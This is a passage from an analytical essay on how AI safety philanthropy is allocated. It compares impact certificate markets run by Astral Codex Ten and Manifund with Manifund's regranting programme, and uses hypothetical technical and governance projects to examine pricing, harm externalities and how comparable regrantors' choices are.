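Most of the shortfall came from a plan to subsidise betting on the prediction market Polymarket. It raised $8,000, more than any other project, and the judges had trouble seeing what it added. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Chen pointed out that a member of the founder's family had supplied $7,400 of the $8,000. He considered that closer to a founder keeping shares than to an outsider's judgement. Without that money, the total investment was about $26,000, roughly what the judges thought the projects were worth. The correction is fair, but it means the largest investment in the market wasn't much of a forecast.

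Other prices were far from the eventual payments because founders had to name a minimum valuation. Max Morawski, who taught at the University of Maryland, sold all the shares in his course on rationality and effective altruism at a valuation of $300. He expected about 10 students and got 60. The judges valued the course at $7,500, so his investor made 25 times the original stake. The founder of the Base Rate Times, a news site built on prediction markets, asked for a valuation of $20,000 and attracted no investors, although an ordinary grant could have paid for the site. He built it anyway, and Alexander later valued it at $6,000.

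Alexander also made a rough calculation that put the value of Morawski's course at $100,000, because a few of its students might give away a tenth of their income or take up useful careers. He didn't trust the result, since the same reasoning would imply that education grants are better than every other kind, and he thought the course had little to do with forecasting. An investor who had correctly predicted $100,000 of benefit would still have received $7,500.

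The judges' method mattered most for an unfinished project, a certificate market for investigative journalism in India. One judge valued it at $50,000 because he saw a 5 to 10 per cent chance that it would be worth more than $1 million. The other four gave much lower figures, so the median was $1,000, while the mean would have been at least $10,000. Alexander conceded that the judges had to predict the future, which certificates were supposed to spare them. He let the holders choose between $1,000 now and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded.

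A commenter generalized from the six-month deadline, arguing that if buyers have limited money and pay early, investors will choose projects that show results early, even when slower ones have a higher expected value. G would have had a draft to show after six months, and G's price would have depended on what the judges thought a legislature might do with that draft.

Alexander gave the experiment 4 out of 10, and Chen gave it 6. Alexander worried most that he and Chen disagreed with the investors' choices, even though the investors were supposed to predict what the two of them would want. Readers suggested that buyers publish a first impression of each project. Alexander replied that his previous grants round had drawn 500 applications, and that writing about all of them would take longer than judging them as usual.

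### The 2024 market and its five buyers

The next Astral Codex Ten market was much broader. Alexander gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects and let rejected applicants sell certificates. Twelve of those applicants reached their minimum funding. They raised about $50,000 at a combined valuation of about $200,000, so investors bought only about a quarter of the shares by value.

Five organisations expected to buy certificates a year later. According to Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024*, two of them covered AI safety, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The others were Alexander's next grants round, a fund for animal welfare and a fund for building the effective altruism community. Together the five gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year, but they didn't reserve a particular amount for certificates. Manifund let each one choose how to value the projects.

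AI projects were more likely than others to end up on this market. In blog passages collected on the archive page *Manifund*, Alexander said he planned to leave more of them to investors because he found them hard to judge and had possible conflicts of interest. He also said the organisers would screen out proposals that risked severe harm.

Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding* lists the first year of a group called AI Safety Tokyo among the projects that reached their minimum. Investors also funded a public Turing test that compared AI models, a video series with an episode on AI risk, and a plan to hand out copies of a Harry Potter fan novel in Bangalore. They backed the last of these because alignment researchers often say the novel drew them into the field.

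It is unclear what the five buyers eventually paid for these projects, if anything. They were due to value the certificates around the end of 2024. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), published that autumn, Alexander wrote that he hadn't got to the impact certificates yet, apparently meaning these. No later announcement of a payment was easy to find as of October 2026. The $200,000 valuation therefore remains a forecast that nobody can check, and the investors have waited much longer than the year they were told to expect.

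There are other reasons to be cautious about the 2024 prices. Investors could win only "charitable dollars", which they had to donate, so a bid could express support for a project as easily as a forecast. A single donor provided about $17,000 of the money for 24 volunteers to invest, at least $500 each, and some of the volunteers strongly disliked seeking a profit. Alexander had already turned down every project on offer, so an investor could profit from his next round only if Alexander valued a result much more highly than he had valued the proposal.

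Manifund reported that the variety of projects made it harder for investors to compare them, but its narrower markets hadn't gone much better. In one for improvements to Manifold, the best projects raised nothing in advance, so a plain prize would have worked as well. In another, people entering Open Philanthropy's essay contest on AI could sell shares in their possible winnings. Few did, and none of them won. Manifund concluded that it hadn't yet found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions.

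### One market for everything, or many small ones

In 2026 one of Manifund's founders offered to run a session on the future of impact markets at a conference about the world after artificial general intelligence. Nobody signed up, although the conference's speakers included Christiano, Alexander, Habryka and Critch, who had all taken an interest in the idea.

In a retrospective, the founder conceded that small trials hadn't proved the case for impact certificates. Few people can judge young projects the way start-up investors do, and at a small scale the arrangement isn't worth its complications. The founder suggested that new groups could get most of the benefits by setting up as companies. Early donors would buy ordinary shares, and a large funder such as Coefficient Giving would later pay the company a prize for good work. T's researchers could probably do this, but it might suit G less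 well, because legislators could be wary of audit rules drafted by a company with shareholders.

The founder still thinks markets are the best known way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, and hopes eventually to have one system for assessing and rewarding impact across all causes. A commenter argued for narrower schemes because they thought most of the work a broad market paid for would have happened anyway, and that people won't respond to a reward they aren't sure of getting. The commenter suggested a market open only to graduates of one fellowship. Alternatively, funders could give their best grantees extra money to spend as they like, or pay generously for large pieces of work completed before an application.

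The founder found this reasonable but replied that a narrow enough market is just a prize. Coefficient Giving was already awarding large sums to groups that had done well, but it did not repay their early backers.

The commenter is probably right about what would work soonest. A fellowship's investors would know the people and the buyer, so they could make better forecasts than investors who had to weigh robotic bees against an AI safety group. But a market for interpretability fellows would price T and not G. If a separate policy market priced G, the two prices would reflect different buyers. Putting T and G on one scale would take something closer to the founder's single system, but the trials give less reason to expect that version than any other.

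### When investors share the gains but not the harm

A retroactive funder can't fine anyone for harm, so a certificate for a disastrous project is worth nothing, the same as one for a useless project. The possibility of disaster therefore doesn't lower the price beforehand, and investors might pay a lot for a project that every one of them expects to do more harm than good. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* sets out this objection and credits Ryan Carey as probably the first to point it out.

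Take the earlier version of Project G, with a 30 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good, and suppose the funder pays $200,000 per unit. Investors expect $600,000, and G costs $400,000. Ignoring delay, they expect a profit of $200,000 whatever harm G might do. The table shows how two proposed penalties would change this:

| | 10% chance of 4 units of harm | 40% chance of 10 units of harm |
|---|---|---|
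| G's expected value | 2.6 units | −1 unit |
| Profit with no penalty | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Profit if harm costs investors a $600,000 deposit | $140,000 | −$40,000 |
| Profit if investors pay $200,000 per unit of harm | $120,000 | −$600,000 |

The deposit stops the dangerous version of G and leaves the milder one profitable. A commenter who proposed deposits suggested starting with small ones and raising them until few harmful projects went ahead. But investors would have to tie up another $600,000 for a $400,000 project, perhaps for years, and someone would have to estimate the danger in advance to set the deposit.

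Other commenters preferred compulsory insurance, with insurers setting the premiums and a trusted board deciding afterwards how much harm a project had done. The team would have to buy the policy before starting work, when few people are thinking about selling certificates. Neither the deposit nor the insurance would help if a project contributed to human extinction, the worst case in AI safety, because nobody would be left to collect the money.

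Betting against harmful projects doesn't work either. If a project has a 10 per cent chance of ending well and earning $1 million, its certificates are worth $100,000 to investors. Someone who bets on a lower price because the other outcomes are terrible will lose money on average.

Another approach is for retroactive funders to pay no more than a project was worth in expectation at the start. The dangerous version of G would then earn nothing even if it turned out well. The critics don't expect buyers to follow this rule. Many will pay for results they like, and hindsight bias makes a lucky gamble look safer than it was. Careful buyers also can't undo the effect of a careless one, because the price depends on the most anyone is likely to pay. Ordinary grants have a similar weakness, since a project needs only one enthusiastic funder, but a market also rewards people for backing projects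 with widely varying outcomes.

Impact Markets, a three-person team that had opened a small certificate market for forum posts, replied that prize contests have always had the same flaw and don't seem to cause catastrophes regularly. Anyone with money and a following can already reward dangerous work. The team also thought investors would rarely risk much on a project that the main buyers hadn't said they wanted. It promised to delete risky certificates, cap their value and limit resales if problems appeared.

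Screening out dangerous projects is reasonable in a small market. In a large one, somebody would have to assess the danger of every project in advance, which brings back much of the work that certificates were meant to remove. The trials so far provide little evidence of how serious the problem is, because the 2023 projects were mostly harmless and the organisers planned to exclude dangerous ones in 2024. The objection is sound, but nobody has measured how much the problem would distort prices with large sums at stake.

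Lobbying could be worse than the objection suggests, because a buyer may pay for the harm itself. Suppose G's group starts campaigning for its rules. It has a 20 per cent chance of getting a good law, and it can add a 10 per cent chance of a bad one by accepting a compromise that writes a weak test into the statute. The damage might not show until an approved model failed years later. If the funder promised $2.5 million for an audit law and can't tell a good one from a bad one, the compromise raises G's price from $342,000 to $512,000, which is enough to cover its $400,000 budget. An AI company that disliked audits could also offer to buy certificates in the campaign against them, and those would have a positive price too.

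For technical work, the most likely harm is that a safety project also makes AI more capable. A comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* argues that markets for public goods will tend to favour AI progress, because so much of it consists of knowledge and software that anyone can use. The benefits come quickly, and these markets don't account for dangers that build up later. Suppose T's method also helps companies train stronger models. A safety funder who would have paid $1 million for T would now pay only $400,000, but a second funder welcomes faster progress and would pay $1.5 million. Investors plan to sell to the second funder, so T's price rises from $455,000 to $682,000, and the team can raise its $600,000 by selling 88 per cent of the shares. A donor who took that price as a measure of T's value for safety would be counting faster AI progress as a safety benefit.

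## Regranting: one person's budget spread across projects

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to one person, the regrantor, who decides alone which projects to fund and how much each one gets. A certificate's price, by contrast, combines many investors' guesses about a future buyer.

Manifund, which also ran the certificate markets, has a regranting programme for AI safety. Donors can pay into the whole programme, add to a particular regrantor's budget or nominate someone new. When a regrantor makes a grant, Manifund publishes the names, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's write-up. Its staff check that the grant is legal for a US charity, which rules out donations to political campaigns. They can veto a grant for any reason, but say they defer strongly to the regrantor. Regrantors may fund their own projects, though these get extra scrutiny. Manifund doesn't restrict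 grants to particular causes, so one regrantor could fund both Project T and Project G.

### From the FTX Future Fund to Manifund

The idea comes from the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (leopold and Beckstead, 2022) announced a first group of 21 regrantors, most with between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. According to Manifund, the fund distributed about $100 million over that period. In a review later in 2022, the fund called regranting very promising for finding new people and projects, although few of those projects could have shown results by then. FTX went bankrupt that November.

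Manifund began its own programme in 2023 with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor and 14 regrantors, who had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. In April 2025 it announced ten AI safety regrantors for the year and said it had raised $2.25 million so far. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 14 people who made grants in the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Seven of them were among the ten announced at the start. Together, the 14 gave $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget, in 146 grants averaging less than $14,000.

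Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* described two possible programmes. A $2 million programme would give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each to start. A $5 million programme would start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. No final list of regrantors or budgets was easy to find at the start of November 2026. By then one regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, was leading a separate $500,000 fund on Manifund's site, according to its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

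### What a choice under a budget reveals

A dollar that a regrantor gives to T can't also go to G, so each grant involves a tradeoff, even though the regrantor never has to write down a value. Suppose a regrantor considers a set of projects all at once and spends a fixed budget on some of them. If they chose well by their own standards, no other selection from that set with the same total cost would have seemed better to them.

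This gives a partial ranking. If the regrantor considered ten projects of equal cost and funded three, each of those three ranks above each of the other seven, which settles 21 of the 45 possible pairs. The order within each group is still unknown, and so is how much better any project is than another.

Suppose Recommender A from the S-process becomes a regrantor with $100,000. A values T's first dollar at 10 and, once T has received the full $100,000, its next dollar at 8.3. T gets everything as long as A values G's first dollar at less than 8.3. The published grant would be the same whether A thought G was useless or nearly as good as T.

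Outsiders usually know even less, because they can see which projects A funded but not which ones A considered:

| Why G received nothing | What A may think G's first dollar is worth |
|---|---|
| A read both proposals and preferred T | Less than 8.3 |
| A never saw G's proposal | Anything |
| A expected another donor to pay for G | Anything, including more than 10 |

The last case is common by design. Manifund asks regrantors to look for projects that large funders don't know about, and says its donors don't want to merely replace Coefficient Giving's money. A regrantor who follows this advice might reject G because it is so good that they are sure someone else will fund it.

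Regrantors also make grants one at a time. If A funds T in March and G applies in June, A compared T with keeping the money for later, the option that "hold" represented in the S-process. A may have expected nothing better to turn up. A grant can also cost a regrantor less than its full amount, because Manifund tops up the budgets of regrantors whose grants it likes.

Finally, a grant may reflect the regrantor's opinion of the applicant more than of the project. Manifund tells regrantors to "fund people, not projects". A regrantor who follows this advice might choose T because its lead researcher is exceptional, even though they believe audit rules matter more than interpretability.

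### Seven governance grants out of 146

The 146 grants of the 2025 cycle can be sorted by project title, with Manifund's short description where it gives one:

- Technical grants pay for research on AI systems, evaluations, software tools, alignment theory, or training people to do these things.
- Governance grants name governance, policy or a treaty as the subject.
- Other grants pay for everything else, including general strategy research, journalism, films, community infrastructure, unrelated causes and titles too vague to place.

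| Regrantor | Technical | Governance | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Kidd | 19 grants, $123,000 | 5 grants, $33,000 | 14 grants, $58,000 |
| Neel Nanda | 12 grants, $110,000 | 1 grant, $5,000 | 9 grants, $335,000 |
| Austin Chen | 7 grants, $17,000 | 1 grant, $5,000 | 22 grants, $70,000 |
| The other 11 | 31 grants, $640,000 | none | 25 grants, $587,000 |
| Total | 69 grants, $890,000 | 7 grants, $43,000 | 70 grants, $1,050,000 |

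Only three of the 14 regrantors funded both kinds of work: Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS; Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind; and Chen, who founded Manifund. The largest governance grant was $12,000 for a group focused on AI safety in China. Three more grants, of $5,000 each, went to the forecasters behind *AI 2027* and are counted as governance because the project's title mentions policy research. The count of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's awards classified recipients by their main work and put the same team under "other".

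The result depends heavily on how one classifies Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI and received $365,000 from five regrantors. Counting it as governance would cut the ratio of technical to governance money from about 21 to 2.2 and raise the number of regrantors who funded both kinds of work from three to five. Technical work received more money either way, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round gave governance work 2.3 times as much as technical work.

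Regrantors do not necessarily think technical work is 21 times as valuable as governance work. A few thousand dollars can pay for a researcher's computing time or a trip to a conference, while a policy group may need an office and several salaries before it can do anything. Regrantors also know far more technical people than policy people. In *Who we'd like as regrantors*, Manifund concedes that its past grants leaned towards technical safety and says it wants to add people who think about policy and advocacy. Five of the 34 people on its wish list for 2026 are in that category. If each had $50,000 and spent it all on governance, together they would give nearly six times what all 14 regrantors gave governance in the 2025 cycle.

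Regrantors' published reasons rarely rank one project against another. Manifund's overview shows the opening lines of 19 explanations for grants to the eight largest projects. None compares a technical project with a governance one, though none of the eight is a governance project under the rule above. In most, the regrantor praises the team or its work, and about five mention difficulty getting money elsewhere. Gavin Leech came closest to a comparison when he supported Apart Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, and listed four similar organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, gave $25,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure. He wrote that this was about half of his remaining budget, and that he had meant the money for individuals studying scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing goals of their own). He was evidently aware that the grant left less for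 that category of work, but he named no particular project that lost out.

### What regranting finds that large funders miss

Manifund says it can get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. That could let Project G have a draft ready in time for a legislative hearing.

Regrantors may also know things that no application would reveal. Timaeus, a technical research group, received its first research funding in 2023, when four regrantors gave $143,200. One of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, had mentored Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, calls this the ideal use of the programme, because a donor who trusts Hubinger benefits from what he privately knows about other people. Hoogland said that the money let the team start months earlier and that other funders could see who was backing the team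 and why. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway.

Manifund also argues for part-time grantmakers on the grounds that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Suppose a professional with $2 million starts with projects that produce 10 units of good per dollar and ends with projects that produce 3. A part-timer whose best projects produce only 5 would still make better use of another $100,000. The argument is plausible when a large funder is short of staff, as Coefficient Giving says it is.

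Manifund's strongest evidence is that Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. Manifund calculates that if the early grants to Timaeus had been an investment, they would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the regranting programme's total budget to date of $5.2 million. It estimates a return of about ten times on early grants to Apollo Research.

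Those multiples put past grants on one scale, but they measure later funding, which depends on an organisation's plans as well as its value. A technical laboratory can use $160 million, while a group like G might get its rules passed, close and never raise more money. On this scale, the regrant to G would look like a failure. Manifund gives no multiple for its best-known policy-related grant, about $37,000 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that has since grown from a part-time operation to five full-time staff.

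Even people inside the programme can disagree about a finished project. Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000 towards a 2024 survey of technical safety research. Richardson says he would have endorsed the grant even knowing the result, but reports that Nanda was less sure it was particularly good. Both this review and the investment calculation concentrate on successes and come from Manifund, which was raising money for regranting at the time. They show that regrantors can find excellent projects early, but not how the average regrant compares with the average grant from anyone else.

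### Friends, overlaps and different bars

The private knowledge that helped Timaeus also favours people who already know a regrantor. Manifund encourages grants within a regrantor's own network, and thinks Hubinger's grants to his mentees are more exciting than his grant to MATS itself, because the mentees are less visible to other funders. But a capable lawyer who has never met an AI researcher is even less visible. Manifund tries to address this by choosing regrantors from different places, fields and employers. This helps only to the extent that the chosen regrantors are varied, and Manifund says many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI laboratories, who meet people like T's team every day.

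Regrantors can also duplicate each other's work. Seven of the eight largest projects received money from more than one regrantor. It may be worthwhile for several people to check a large grant, but their agreement is hard to interpret when each can see the others' decisions. In March 2026, four regrantors each gave $10,000 to Transluce, a laboratory that builds tools for examining AI models. They might have reached the same conclusion separately, or three might have followed the first.

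A third weakness is that nobody requires the regrantors to apply the same funding bar. Suppose one regrantor spends their last $20,000 on a project worth 3 units of value per dollar, while another has run out of money and turns away a project worth 6. Moving the $20,000 to the second project would double the good it does, but neither regrantor has a reason to notice. Topping up the second regrantor's budget would help, but to do that well, Manifund would need to know how good the rejected project was, which it can't learn from a list of past grants.

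A regrantor who chooses carelessly may get a smaller budget next time. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* proposed raising the budgets of regrantors who do well, partly because this "quantifies their track record". For 2026, Manifund also lets people with enough money become self-funded regrantors, as *Why self-fund your regranting* explains. They would lose their own money on a bad grant, so their choices might reveal more about what they value, though they would still reveal nothing about projects the regrantors never saw.

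### Ways to make the choices comparable

The easiest improvement would be for regrantors to publish their runners-up. If A wrote "I funded T, and G was my second choice", readers would know that A had considered both. Asking A for the smallest grant to T that A would prefer to $100,000 for G could turn the ranking into a ratio. With the curves A drew in the S-process, the answer is about $36,000, so at that scale a dollar to T does about 2.8 times as much good as a dollar to G. Some regrantors might refuse to name rejected applicants, since a public rejection by a well-known researcher could hurt a small group's chances elsewhere. They could instead describe the best governance proposal they turned down without naming it.

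A shared pool of proposals would address a different gap by giving regrantors the chance to see the same projects. One recent trial, grantmaking.ai, recruited three Manifund regrantors as its first reviewers, according to *Find funding fast*. It received 581 applications and distributed $1 million among 33 of them. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. A reader learns more from knowing that G was endorsed but not funded than from knowing only that it is missing from a list of grants. But three people can't study 581 applications closely, and a reviewer who endorses both T and G hasn't said which is better.

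The third possibility is to let a later assessment decide each regrantor's budget, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its speculation grants. Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, does a version of this by inviting "direct grantors" to make immediate grants on their own authority, then repaying them from the first money the next round allocates to the same project. It also imports applications from Manifund, so evaluators can see much of what regrantors see.

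Suppose one direct grantor gives $100,000 to T and another gives $100,000 to G. Recommender A's curves then determine how a $400,000 round is split, with $375,000 going to T and $25,000 to G. The first grantor gets the full $100,000 back and the second gets $25,000. If the round had $1 million, A would fund both projects in full and both grantors would recover everything. The repayments reflect the same evaluator's judgment of a technical and a governance grant, but the size of the round determines how much worse the grant to G appears.
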